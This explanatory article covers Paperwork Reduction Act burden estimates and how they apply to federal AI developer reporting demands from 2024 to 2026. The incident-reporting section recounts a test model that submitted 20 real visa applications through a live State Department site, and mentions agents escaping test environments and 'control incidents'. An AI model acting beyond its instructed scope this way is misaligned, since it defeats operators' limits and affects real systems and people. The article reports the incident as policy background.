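# Paperwork Reduction Act burden estimates for federal AI developer reporting rules

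## What the Paperwork Reduction Act asks of an agency

The Paperwork Reduction Act (PRA) governs how US federal agencies collect information from the public. Congress passed it in 1980 and rewrote it in 1995. Before an agency sends out a form, runs a survey or orders companies to file reports, it must estimate how much time and money respondents will spend answering, and publish that estimate for public comment. It then needs approval from the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a small office within the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which works for the president.

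In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, proposed a rule that would have required companies to report every quarter on their advanced AI models and large computing clusters. BIS estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year, and trade associations told the agency that this was too low.

### Why Congress passed it

The procedure behind that number long predates AI. Congress tried to coordinate federal requests for information and eliminate duplicates with the Federal Reports Act of 1942. In 1974, worried about "an unprecedented paperwork burden," it set up a Commission on Federal Paperwork, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA)* (2025), a history and overview for members of Congress.

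The commission noticed that agencies demanded nearly the same data in slightly different formats more often than they demanded exactly the same information twice, which was rare. Mechanick (2025), in *Don't just poke holes in the PRA*, repeats one of the commission's examples from 1977, in which a set of health funding regulations called for information that overlapped by 50 to 75 percent with what the same bureau had already received. An agency has little reason to look for this kind of waste because other people do the extra work. The 1980 Act therefore created OIRA and gave it the power to review every agency's requests centrally.

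Congress' *Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995* (1995) set out to make agencies "more responsible and publicly accountable" for the burden they impose. The Office of Management and Budget's *Controlling Paperwork Burdens on the Public* (1995) describes the two changes that matter most for burden estimates. Agencies now had to publish a proposed collection for 60 days of comment before sending it to OIRA. The Act also explicitly covered information that people must give to third parties or to the public, so a rule that makes a company label its product counts even if the government never receives the information.

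### What the law counts

The definitions are in the statute, at section 3502 of title 44 of the US Code, and in OMB's regulation for carrying it out, part 1320 of title 5 of the Code of Federal Regulations (5 CFR 1320).

A *collection of information* is a federal request or requirement that ten or more persons answer the same questions, keep the same records or disclose the same facts. The regulation, *Controlling Paperwork Burdens on the Public* (eCFR, 2025), extends the term beyond paper forms to contracts, telephone requests, interview guides and automated data collection. The term covers voluntary surveys as well as mandatory reports.

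Neither set of definitions includes *respondent*. In practice a respondent is any "person" who has to answer, and the regulation defines "person" to include individuals, partnerships, corporations, associations, and state, local and tribal governments.

*Burden* is the time, effort and money that people spend to produce, keep or provide information for a federal agency. The statute lists what to count: reading the instructions, acquiring and using technology, adjusting existing ways of complying, searching data sources, completing and reviewing the response, and sending it. The regulation adds training staff and developing new systems. If a company has to build a tool to measure what an agency asks about, the estimate should include the cost of building it as well as the time spent filling in the form.

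An agency can exclude work that respondents would do anyway in the normal course of business, such as keeping ordinary company records, from the burden only if it demonstrates that the work is usual and customary. Under the regulation, a federal request for information that a state also collects is presumed to impose a burden, except to the extent that the agency shows the state would require the information even without the federal request.

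### From draft to approval

In the ordinary process, agency staff first draft the questions and estimate the burden. Section 1320.8 of the regulation calls for a specific, objectively supported estimate. The agency then publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and takes comments for 60 days.

After considering the comments, the agency sends OIRA an information collection request. Its main document is the *supporting statement*, in which the agency justifies the collection and shows how it calculated the burden. The request also includes a summary of the public comments and what the agency did about them. By the date it submits the request, the agency must also send a second notice to the Federal Register, which opens another 30 days for comments, addressed to OIRA.

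These notices follow a standard format. The Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activity Under OMB Review* (2023), a notice about a federal grant programme for urban areas, invites comment on whether the information is necessary and has practical utility, whether the burden estimate is accurate, and how to improve the quality and clarity of the information. Anyone can therefore dispute an agency's estimate of hours by submitting a comment.

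The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) is an example of such a notice. BIS surveys American industry under the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets it compel companies to answer. It published a 60-day notice about these surveys in June 2025 and a 30-day notice in late August. BIS estimated that 28,000 respondents would spend an average of 11 hours each, for a total of 308,000 *burden hours*. Burden hours are calculated by multiplying respondents by responses per year by hours per response, and here the number of responses per year is one.

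BIS was renewing a *generic clearance*, a single approval that covers a series of similar surveys whose details the agency settles later. The 11-hour average must therefore cover some questionnaires that BIS had not yet written.

Under the eCFR's *Clearance of collections of information, other than those contained in proposed rules*, OIRA has 60 days to approve the collection, instruct the agency to change it, or disapprove it, and must allow at least 30 days for comments before deciding. An approved collection receives an *OMB control number*. The agency must display this number, and cannot penalise anyone for failing to respond to a collection that lacks one. If OIRA does not respond by the deadline, the agency can request a number, which OIRA must issue and which is valid for no more than a year.

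An approval lasts at most three years. To renew it, the agency must seek comment again, apply at least 60 days before the approval expires, and explain how it has used the information. OIRA can also reopen an approval early if relevant circumstances have changed or if the original burden estimates were "materially in error". This is one of the few points in the procedure where a bad estimate itself has a consequence, and OIRA decides whether to act.

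The two comment periods alone take 90 days. Mechanick argues that they rarely produce meaningful input while adding months of delay, and that some agencies give up on useful collections as a result. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, considered a Federal Register notice a poor way to learn the burden of responding. It suggested that Congress require agencies to consult likely respondents in other ways as well, but Congress had not done so by February 2026.

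### When the collection sits inside a proposed rule

An agency that wants to create a reporting duty by regulation, as BIS did in 2024, follows a different clearance process, which the eCFR's *Clearance of collections of information in proposed rules* describes.

The proposed rule itself serves as the 60-day notice. Its preamble, the explanatory text before the legal text, must state that the agency has submitted the collection to OMB and direct comments to OIRA. The submission must reach OMB no later than the day the proposal is published. OMB then has 60 days to file any comments, which go into the public record of the rulemaking.

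When the agency publishes the final rule, it faces a stricter requirement than any on the ordinary path. It must explain how the collection responds to comments from OMB or the public, and either identify each change it made or explain why it rejected the comments. A trade association that disputes the hour estimate in a proposed rule is therefore owed a written reply, but only if the agency issues a final rule.

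The agency submits the final rule to OMB by the day of publication, and OMB has another 60 days to approve the collection, order changes or disapprove it. At this stage, OMB can object if the agency filed the original submission late or substantially changed the collection without giving OMB at least 60 days' notice. Otherwise, OMB can object only if it filed comments on the proposal, the agency's response was unreasonable, and the collection is unnecessary for the agency's work. An OIRA reviewer who doubts the estimate therefore has good reason to say so at the proposal stage, because without comments on file the office loses most of its power to change the final rule.

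### The tests OIRA applies

The statute requires OIRA to decide whether the agency needs the information to perform its functions properly and whether the information has *practical utility*. The regulation defines practical utility as actual usefulness, "not merely the theoretical or potential" kind, and ties it to the agency's ability to process what it receives in good time, so reports that pile up unread would fail the test. The agency must also certify that the office collecting the information "has planned and allocated resources" for managing and using it (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014).

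Section 1320.5(d) of the regulation adds two tests. The agency must show that it has taken every reasonable step to ensure that the collection does not duplicate information it could get elsewhere and is the least burdensome way to get what the agency needs.

None of these tests limits the number of hours. A collection can take up millions of hours of the public's time and still pass if the agency needs the information and has no less burdensome way to get it. The least-burden test depends on the estimate, because OIRA cannot compare a quarterly report with an annual one unless someone has estimated the hours each would take.

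OIRA probably rebuilds few burden estimates from scratch, so the agency usually has to get the arithmetic right itself. The Congressional Research Service reports that OIRA approves the vast majority of requests, that more than 1,000 can be under review at once, and that over 10,000 approved collections can be in force at a given time. Because approvals last at most three years, keeping 10,000 collections in force requires about 3,300 decisions a year. OIRA had the equivalent of 55 full-time employees in fiscal year 2023, and they also review regulations and oversee privacy and statistical policy.

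### Where the numbers are

In the supporting statement, the agency answers 18 standard questions. The early ones correspond to the tests and cover why the agency needs the information, how it will use it, and what it has done to avoid duplication. Question 8 covers the public comments and any consultation outside the agency.

The burden estimate starts at question 12, where the agency gives the number of respondents, how often they will respond and how many hours each response takes, and then puts a dollar value on that time. Question 13 covers other costs to respondents, such as equipment, software and outside contractors. Question 14 covers the government's own cost of running the collection. In question 15 the agency explains any change since its last estimate.

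OIRA posts these documents on a public website, reginfo.gov, but they are hard to search in bulk. The site has no public interface for other software and caps each query at 1,000 results, according to *reginfo-tools* (Marcum 2026), a former OIRA official's account of writing software to search it. The dollar value of respondents' time is even harder to find. The American Action Forum's *The Hidden Cost of Federal Paperwork* points out that agencies calculate it in the supporting statement but are told not to enter it in OIRA's database, so anyone who wants it has to open the statements one at a time.

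### The government-wide total

The latest official annual total of these estimates is 10.503 billion hours for fiscal year 2023, up from 10.343 billion the year before, according to the Office of Management and Budget's *Tackling the Time Tax* (2024). The Treasury, which collects taxes, accounts for about 63 percent of it. The Commerce Department, including BIS, accounts for 45.8 million hours, so a new collection of 5,000 hours would increase the department's total by about 0.01 percent.

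The biggest source of the increase was "adjustments", which added 171 million hours. These are changes made when the requirements stay the same but the agency revises its estimate or expects a different number of respondents. At the Securities and Exchange Commission, adjustments alone raised the agency's total by a quarter in one year. New statutes added 49 million hours and agencies' own decisions added 16 million, while lapsed or discontinued collections took away 77 million.

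OMB also keeps a running inventory of approved collections, which gives different totals. The American Action Forum's *Biden's Paperwork Burden Report Shows Need for Structural Reform* lists 12.1 billion hours in September 2024. CPA Practice Advisor's *Americans to Spend 11.6 Billion Hours Completing Federal Compliance Forms* (2026) reports that the total had fallen to 11.6 billion by March 2026, based on an analysis of OMB's data by the company Use Postal.

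### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The two clearance paths described above were still in the regulation in July 2026, but OMB had changed the speed of review for rules that cut regulation. A memorandum from autumn 2025 set presumptive deadlines of 28 or 14 days for OIRA to review such rules, depending on their complexity, according to the National Law Review's *Trump Administration Issues New Guidance to Boost Deregulatory Initiatives* (2025). The memorandum does not define a deregulatory action. Arnold & Porter's *New OMB Memorandum Signals Push to Accelerate Deregulatory Actions* (2025) notes that it refers to an order from the first Trump administration, which counted information collection requests as deregulatory actions if they streamlined reporting. A request may therefore qualify for the faster review if it lightens a reporting duty, but not if it creates a new one.

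Congress has been exempting individual programmes from the procedure altogether. Mechanick counts 16 exemptions enacted between 2019 and 2024, up from 8 in the previous six years. There is no central list of the exempted collections, and OMB's database does not include their burden hours.

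## When a request to AI developers needs an estimate

Only a handful of companies train the largest AI models, and the PRA covers only requests to ten or more persons. An agency may therefore be able to question every leading developer without estimating the burden. This depends largely on whether the agency asks in a letter or in a regulation.

### Counting to ten

Under the test in section 1320.3(c) of the regulation, the count includes everyone an agency sends the same questions to within any 12-month period. An agency that sends them to six companies in March and four more in October has therefore reached ten.

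According to the eCFR, the count also includes independent entities to which the first recipient is likely to pass the request, such as separately incorporated subsidiaries and affiliates. It excludes a respondent's own employees, contractors it hires to help it comply, and federal employees doing their jobs. If an agency interviews twelve engineers who answer on behalf of four employers, the count is four.

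The questions must also be identical for the requirement to apply. A question for a single company does not ordinarily count as "information" under the regulation, and neither do unscripted follow-up questions that clarify the answers to an approved collection. An agency that writes a different letter to each developer is less likely to need an estimate than one that sends them all the same form.

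The regulation treats any reporting requirement in a "rule of general applicability" as involving ten or more persons, even if it covers fewer. For a request addressed to "all or a substantial majority of an industry", it only presumes this, and an agency can ordinarily rebut a presumption with evidence.

The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) reads the first of these provisions strictly. MSHA's *Can one conduct a data collection without PRA approval* advises staff to consider a rule generally applicable unless they can show that there could never be ten respondents. This guidance does not bind BIS, but it fits the wording of the regulation.

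### Six letters, a regulation and a questionnaire

If an agency sends the same letter to six named developers, it needs neither an estimate nor OMB's approval on a plain count, because the letter reaches fewer than ten persons. But the count could rise to twelve if each company has to pass the letter to one separately incorporated affiliate.

The presumption about industries could also apply, because the regulation does not define an industry. Six companies may be a substantial majority of those that train the largest models, though they are a tiny fraction of those that build AI products. The agency could reply that an industry of six does not contain ten persons, which seems a good rebuttal, but under section 1320.18 OMB determines whether the Act applies.

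If the agency writes a regulation with a threshold that only six companies currently meet, the Act still applies because other companies could cross the threshold later. BIS took this approach in its 2024 proposal. An agency estimates the burden from the number of respondents it expects, not from the Act's ten-person minimum. If six companies each spend 50 hours on each of four quarterly reports, the burden is 6 × 4 × 50 = 1,200 hours.

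A voluntary questionnaire to twelve developers also needs an estimate, because the Act covers optional requests sent to ten or more respondents. The agency could avoid the estimate by publishing a general request for comments in the Federal Register or holding a public hearing. The regulation does not ordinarily count what people submit in those ways as "information."

The test depends on how many persons receive a request, regardless of how much work it requires, which produces a slightly odd result. An agency must estimate the burden of a voluntary questionnaire that takes twelve companies an hour each, but may not have to do so for a compulsory letter that takes six companies a thousand hours each.

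### Exemptions

Section 3518 of the statute exempts some collections regardless of the number of respondents, and section 1320.4 of the regulation restates the exemptions. They include federal criminal investigations, civil actions in which the United States is a party, certain antitrust demands, and administrative investigations of specific individuals or companies.

The exemption for administrative investigations applies only after the agency has opened a case file or its equivalent on a particular party. It does not cover general investigations of a category of companies, such as an entire industry. The Commerce Department could question one developer about a suspected violation without estimating the burden, but it could not use this exemption to send the same questions to every developer to look for violations.

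The regulation also exempts intelligence activities, as defined in Executive Order 12333 (the 1981 order that governs the intelligence agencies), and cryptologic work that protects government communications. This could matter for AI because the National Security Agency (NSA) now helps decide which models the government reviews. An intelligence agency's involvement alone probably does not exempt a request. The exemption covers information collected "during the conduct of" intelligence activities, and a general safety report to a civilian department would be hard to describe that way.

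Congress can also exempt a particular collection by statute, as it did in the 16 cases that Mechanick counted.

### Emergency clearance

An agency that cannot wait for the normal procedure can ask OMB for emergency clearance. The agency head, or the senior official responsible for paperwork, must determine in writing that the information is essential to the agency's mission and needed before the usual time periods end.

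The agency must also justify not following the normal procedure by pointing to an unanticipated event, likely public harm, or the likelihood that delay would disrupt the collection or cause the agency to miss a legal deadline. A serious incident involving an AI model could plausibly meet this test.

Under the emergency provision, OMB can shorten or drop the comment periods and waive the Federal Register notice. The provision does not waive the burden estimate, but the public may not have a chance to dispute it before the collection begins.

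Emergency approval lasts at most 90 days from the day OMB receives the request. The ordinary procedure can take 120 days or more, so an agency that wants to keep collecting the information has to start that procedure almost immediately and may still face a gap between approvals.

### What happens if an agency skips the procedure

Section 3512 of the statute, the public protection provision, bars penalising people who ignore a collection without a valid OMB control number. It also bars penalties if the agency fails to tell respondents that they need not answer a collection without a number.

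"Penalty" here includes fines, court judgments, and the denial or withdrawal of a licence, grant or other benefit. A respondent can raise the defence at any point in an agency proceeding or in court.

The protection does not depend on the estimate's accuracy. If BIS told OIRA that a survey would take 10 hours and it took 500, a company that refused to answer would have no defence under section 3512 as long as the survey displayed a valid number and the required notice. The company could still ask OMB to reopen the approval.

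Respondents have made "numerous attempts" to use the provision, according to *Paperwork Reduction Act*, a legal reference chapter. The federal appeals court for the western states has distinguished requirements set by an agency from duties set by statute. In *United States v. Smith* (1989), it reversed the convictions of miners who had worked in a national forest without an approved plan of operations, because the Forest Service's requirement to file one displayed no control number. In *United States v. Hicks* (1991), it refused to protect a man who had not filed tax returns, because his duty to file came from a statute.

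The regulation now contains the same distinction, with tax returns as one example. A missing control number can excuse a company from a duty that an agency created, but not from one that Congress imposed directly.

Anyone can ask OMB to review whether a collection complies with the Act, so a company can object before it faces a penalty. OMB must ordinarily respond within 60 days unless the request is frivolous. In *Hyatt v. Office of Management and Budget* (2018), the same appeals court held that judges can review OMB's response.

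### The January 2024 survey

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing the most powerful AI models or possessing very large computing clusters. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 under the Defense Production Act (DPA). A company that wilfully refuses to answer a DPA survey risks a fine of up to $10,000, and an individual can go to prison for up to a year.

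The survey was a direct request to companies, not a regulation, so the provision on rules of general applicability did not apply. If BIS sent the survey to fewer than ten persons, and the presumption about industries did not bring it under the Act, BIS needed no estimate. If BIS sent it to ten or more, BIS needed a control number. BIS could have used its existing generic clearance for DPA surveys if the new survey met the terms of that clearance.

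It is still unclear how many companies received the survey, whether it displayed a control number, and what burden estimate, if any, came with it. A control number normally appears on the front page or first screen. The lack of a separate Federal Register notice would not show that BIS broke the law, because a survey of fewer than ten persons, or one under a generic clearance, does not necessarily need its own round of public comment.

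If the survey did require a number and lacked one, a company that refused to answer would probably have had a good defence. The DPA lets the government demand information but does not itself list the questions an AI developer must answer, so the survey seems more like the miners' plan of operations than a tax return.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The revocation ended the instruction to the Commerce Department but left the DPA in force.

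### Model review since June 2026

The federal government has since made new requests of AI developers, the first in Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The order told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could find out whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model", a category based on a model's ability to carry out cyber operations. Developers would then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

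The order says it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, but the pressure to take part may be stronger than the word "voluntary" suggests. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration had required Anthropic, a leading developer, to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the arrangement as a de facto licensing system.

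It is hard to tell whom the framework covers. The order leaves the NSA and other agencies to define "covered frontier model" through a classified process. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the White House finalised the framework in August but did not publish it. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the companies that had read it by September were mainly the big ones. Conner wrote on 13 October that the framework was still unpublished and its coverage unclear.

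The PRA can still apply even though the framework is voluntary. A better argument against applying it is that much of the review does not collect "information" in the legal sense. The regulation ordinarily excludes product samples and facts that government employees observe directly, and officials who test a model are arguably observing it directly. But the agency would need an estimate if it sent ten or more developers a standard questionnaire about how they trained their models.

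When a framework is unpublished, people outside the process cannot tell whether it contains such a questionnaire or check its estimated burden hours. The PRA regulation lets OMB waive public notices that would reveal trade secrets or defeat the purpose of a collection, so secrecy does not by itself prove that the agencies ignored the Act.

### Incident reports since October 2026

The demand for incident reports looks more like an ordinary reporting duty. The demand came after a model that Anthropic was testing submitted 20 visa applications through a live State Department website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, which failed to load. The department processed none of the applications.

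On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that President Trump had just created, responded with a statement to the news site Axios. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reported that the statement described notification and remediation as mandatory for all AI companies and as a national security obligation. The statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement.

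The task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October. Officials discussed no new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). They assigned Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, to build a system for developers to report breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The task force has until mid-February 2027, 120 days from that meeting, to decide how the government should handle the technology.

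It is therefore doubtful that the October demand is legally binding, even though officials called it mandatory. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) concluded on 30 November that no federal law clearly requires companies to report when their models break out of a test environment, and that US reporting duties come mostly from state laws. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and similar laws in New York and Illinois will set a 72-hour deadline from the start of 2027. These state laws don't need a federal burden estimate, because the PRA binds only federal agencies.

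A demand addressed to all AI companies would easily meet the ten-person threshold if it amounted to a collection of information. It would not be exempt because the White House issued it, since the statute's definition of an agency includes the Executive Office of the President. The exemption for investigations of specific companies might cover questions to Anthropic about the visa applications, but not a standing duty for the whole industry.

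Aydogan's article mentions neither a control number nor an estimate of hours. The omission is weak evidence, because news reports seldom include such details. Michael's office also had very little to estimate in October. It cannot work out how many reports to expect or how long each will take until it decides which incidents count and what a report must contain.

On 16 October the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices that give a better idea of the work developers might have to do. Hoefer explains that the practices define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set, and that they also cover near-misses. Under the practices, developers should preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agent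 did, keep tamper-resistant logs, find the root cause and write an after-action report.

All of this could take far longer than filling in a form. The practices may or may not count as a collection of information. A standard request that developers keep particular logs and send particular facts to the three agencies probably counts, even if there is no penalty for refusing, while general advice on good engineering probably doesn't.

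The government had softened its approach by mid-November. The task force advised agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that voluntarily report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article on a software vendor's news page. Michael was still discussing standard reporting protocols with the companies.

If agencies adopt this advice, companies may have to file a report to obtain a benefit, and the PRA covers that kind of collection too. Under section 1320.6, an agency that uses a form without a control number cannot withhold a benefit just because a company did not fill in the form. The agency must let the company prove in some other reasonable way that it qualifies.

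### The House bill of June 2026

Congress could replace these informal demands with a statutory duty. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026. The bill would require developers of frontier models to tell the Secretary of Commerce about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents within seven days of discovering them, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The Commerce Department would have to pass the most serious reports to congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours.

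The Commerce Department would decide which models the bill covers. It would have to consult developers and other experts on the reporting thresholds to avoid "unnecessary burdens" on the industry. PYMNTS's summary of the bill does not mention the PRA, and a promise to avoid unnecessary burdens does not exempt the department from it. Unless the bill's text contains an exemption, the PRA would apply as usual. If the department set the thresholds by regulation, it would have to estimate the burden even if only three or four companies met them.

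A statute would make OMB's approval easier to obtain. OMB must treat a collection as necessary if Congress has specifically mandated it, although it still assesses whatever the agency chooses for itself, which here would include the thresholds and probably the form. OMB also normally refuses to approve a collection that gives respondents fewer than 30 days to prepare a written response. To justify a shorter deadline, the agency must show that a statute requires it or demonstrate some other substantial need.

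The bill would also weaken the defence for a company that failed to report. If the statute itself imposed the duty, a missing control number might not protect the company, just as it did not protect the man who filed no tax returns. The company could still argue that it had no duty until the Commerce Department set the thresholds, and that the missing number should therefore excuse it.

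## How agencies calculate the hours

Agencies calculate annual burden hours by multiplying the number of respondents by the number of responses each submits per year and the hours each response takes. If companies have extra work at the start, the agency spreads those hours over the years of the approval and adds them to the annual total. Agencies have more difficulty deciding which work to count and finding out how long it takes.

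### An invented example

Suppose an agency orders ten AI developers to report every quarter on their large training runs for new models. The hours in the table below are fictional, but the tasks follow the list of burdens in OMB's *Definitions* (2011), a section of the PRA regulation. Three of the nine entries cover technology for collecting and checking information, for processing and storing it, and for sending it.

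| Task | Hours per company | How often | Hours a year, all ten companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the instructions | 30 | Once | 100 |
| Building a system to track computing use | 210 | Once | 700 |
| Training staff | 60 | Once | 200 |
| Searching records | 12 | Quarterly | 480 |
| Writing the report | 16 | Quarterly | 640 |
| Reviewing it | 10 | Quarterly | 400 |
| Sending it | 2 | Quarterly | 80 |
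| **Total** | | | **2,600** |

The quarterly tasks take 40 hours per report, so the recurring burden for 10 companies is 10 × 4 × 40 = 1,600 hours a year. The start-up tasks take 300 hours per company, or 3,000 hours in all. Spreading those hours over a three-year approval adds 1,000 hours a year, which brings the annual estimate to 2,600 hours.

GAO's 2018 audit of burden estimates, *Paperwork Reduction Act*, describes this averaging as the general method when an approval runs for the full three years. The average can differ from the hours in every actual year. The ten developers would spend 4,600 hours in the first year and 1,600 in each of the next two, so a company that used the published figure to budget for its first year would budget far too little. In *Estimating Paperwork Burden* (1999), a request for advice on improving its guidance, OMB asked whether agencies should report each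 year separately instead, but agencies were still using the three-year average when GAO did its audit.

Averaging also makes the burden appear to fall at renewal. After three years the companies have built their systems and trained their staff, so the agency can drop the start-up work and publish an estimate of 1,600 hours, 38 percent lower than the previous one, even though the rule has not changed.

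The hours also depend on who does the work. If each developer hires a software firm to build the tracking system, the agency subtracts 700 hours a year from the estimate and reports the work as a dollar cost in its answer to question 13 of the supporting statement. OIRA's guide for agencies, *Estimate burden*, tells them to report the cost of outside consultants, contractors and lawyers as a lump sum. OMB described a similar problem in 1999, when it noted that a company that replaces manual work with software spends fewer hours, but its costs may go up or down. Two estimates in hours are comparable only if respondents divide the work between staff and suppliers in roughly the same way.

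### Where the numbers come from

Agencies often take the number of respondents from records they already have. GAO found that the Department of Agriculture used past applications to estimate how many people would apply for food assistance, and that the Department of Transportation took its count of truck drivers and trucking companies from a handbook of industry statistics. Agencies also use data from outside government. To estimate how often drug companies would have to provide patient guides, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used a pharmacy association's figures on the number of drugs on the market and the share that needed a guide.

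AI developers are hard to count because a reporting threshold can cover companies that have not yet trained a large model. In 2024, BIS could start with the companies it had already identified for its January survey, but it still had to guess how many others would cross the threshold during the approval period.

The number of responses per year is easy to find if the rule sets a schedule. For example, a quarterly report means four responses a year. For incident reports, the agency has to forecast how often incidents will occur, which is much less certain.

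Hours per response are usually the weakest of the three numbers. GAO examined four agencies that accounted for more than 85 percent of federal burden hours, and only the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) reported gathering original data. Every year the IRS asks a representative sample of taxpayers how much time and money they spent on their returns. It combines the answers with its own tax data in a model that also forecasts the effect of new laws and technology.

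The other three agencies used available data and filled the gaps with professional judgment. The Department of Agriculture took one component of its estimate from a 2004 study, in which food assistance applicants spent an average of 2.2 hours travelling to interviews. The Department of Health and Human Services had no data on how long some health privacy tasks took, so it asked its own security experts.

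In instructions reproduced by the NRC (the federal nuclear safety regulator), OMB tells agencies not to estimate hours with special surveys like the IRS's unless OMB directs them to. It recommends consulting fewer than ten potential respondents instead, which keeps the consultation below the PRA's ten-person threshold for needing approval. Washington Headquarters Services' *Supporting Statement Outline*, a Defense Department template, encourages staff to test a questionnaire on nine people or fewer.

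Nine companies could include every developer of the largest AI models, though they would be a tiny sample of American manufacturers. An agency writing a rule for those developers could ask nearly all of them how long a draft report would take without exceeding the nine-company limit.

Agencies seldom seem to consult the public about burden hours beyond the required notices. Of the 200 large collections in GAO's audit, 113 had supporting statements that mentioned additional consultation, but only six of those indicated that it dealt with the hours.

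Industry feedback can change a burden estimate substantially. The FDA originally estimated that a pharmacist would take about 5 seconds to give a patient a medication guide. During the 2001 renewal, a distributor pointed out that some pharmacists would have to print the guide first, and the FDA raised its estimate to 3 minutes.

The *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimates that a congressionally mandated survey of microelectronics companies will take 1,000 respondents 16 hours each, for a total of 16,000 hours. BIS based the 16 hours on its past experience and on feedback from companies in several industries, including rocket propulsion and underwater acoustic equipment. It also field-tested the draft survey with outside experts and company representatives.

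Past surveys are a reasonable basis for estimating the hours a survey of this kind will take. BIS had run nearly 100 surveys and assessments in 30 years, and it described most of the data it wanted as common management information that takes little time to gather. Past surveys are much less useful for estimating how long a developer needs to explain the results of a safety test. The microelectronics figure is higher than the 11-hour average in BIS's generic clearance. BIS deducted the 16,000 hours from the clearance's total.

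OIRA's guide repeats OMB's long-standing view that measuring burden is "often difficult and imprecise in the absolute" but that agencies can measure changes reliably. If that is right, burden hours work best for comparing versions of the same form, and a new reporting rule for AI developers has no earlier version to compare against.

### When a few companies do most of the work

The average of 40 hours per report in the invented example could mean that ten similar companies each need about 40 hours. It could also mean that two large developers need 140 hours each and eight small ones need 15 each, since 2 × 140 + 8 × 15 = 400 hours. In that case, no company spends close to 40 hours, and the two large developers account for 70 percent of the hours.

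The total is still correct despite the uneven distribution, but the unevenness makes an estimate easy to get wrong. If an agency consults only three of the small developers, who each report 15 hours, it will calculate 10 × 4 × 15 = 600 hours a year for the quarterly work, when the true figure is 1,600. If it consults only the two large ones, it will calculate 5,600. If two more small developers cross the threshold, an agency that uses the average will add 320 hours a year to its estimate, although the two will spend only 120 between them.

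An average also makes comments harder to interpret. A large developer that needs 140 hours can correctly say that an average of 40 is far too low for its own report, even when the agency's total is right. To tell whether the total is wrong, the agency has to know how many other companies resemble the commenter.

The estimated time per response can vary widely within a single filing. The Federal Communications Commission's 2026 request for a set of broadcasting rules covered 40,686 responses and 6,570 hours, according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises regulatory notices. The average is just under ten minutes per response, but individual responses ranged from 0.004 hours (about 14 seconds) to 15 hours.

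OMB's instructions tell agencies to show the range of hours if burden varies widely with a respondent's activity, size or complexity. OIRA's guide goes further and calls for a frequency distribution (a table of how many respondents fall into each band of hours), with the reasons for the differences. In the microelectronics statement, BIS acknowledged that the time would vary with company size, record keeping and product lines, but its answer on hours gave only the average.

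### Work that companies would do anyway

For AI developers, the exclusion for "usual and customary" work could matter more than any of the three numbers in the formula.

In red-teaming, staff or outside experts attack a model to find out whether it will do something dangerous. As a hypothetical example, a rule requires ten developers to run a thorough red-team exercise once a year and report the results to the government. The exercise takes 2,000 hours, and writing up the results takes another 30. Eight of the developers already run the exercise for their own reasons, so the rule adds only 30 hours of work for each of them. The other two would not otherwise have run it, so the rule adds 2,030 hours for each.

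The correct estimate is 8 × 30 + 2 × 2,030 = 4,300 hours. If the agency wrongly treats red-teaming as customary for every developer, it will publish 300 hours. If it cannot show that red-teaming is customary for any of them, it has to count every exercise and publish 20,300 hours. The last two estimates differ by a factor of almost 70, even though both use the same numbers from the example.

Many developers would already do some of the required work but not all of it. A developer may already test whether its model helps people make biological weapons but not whether the model can copy itself to other computers. Or it may run the right test but keep only rough notes, in which case the testing is customary but the extra documentation is not. The agency therefore has to assess each task separately.

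Agencies have not always applied the exclusion carefully. Transportation officials told GAO that they had left the dollar value of respondents' time out of some estimates because the work was incidental to routine business. GAO objected that the department had counted the hours for the same work, which implied that the work was not incidental. An agency using the exclusion has to leave the work out of both its hour and dollar estimates.

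The Congressional Research Service's *Burden and the Paperwork Reduction Act* (2024) describes a collection whose burden the Labor Department called minimal because state employment services already had to keep the records to do their normal work. An agency can easily defend that kind of record keeping as customary. AI safety testing is newer and varies more between companies, so an agency would need evidence of what each group of developers does to make the same argument.

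The evidence may also become harder to interpret after a rule takes effect. The exclusion covers what companies would do in the normal course of their activities. If all ten developers are red-teaming their models three years later, two of them may be doing so only because of the rule. An agency that called the practice customary and dropped the 4,000 hours of new testing from its renewal could therefore be leaving out work the rule caused.

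### If a rule asks only for results that exist

The 2024 proposal is a harder case because it did not clearly require anyone to run tests. Its preamble (Federal Register, 2024) refers to "the results of any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on several dangers, including biological weapons and self-replication. Executive Order 14110, which the proposal was meant to carry out, called for a model's performance "in relevant AI red-team testing".

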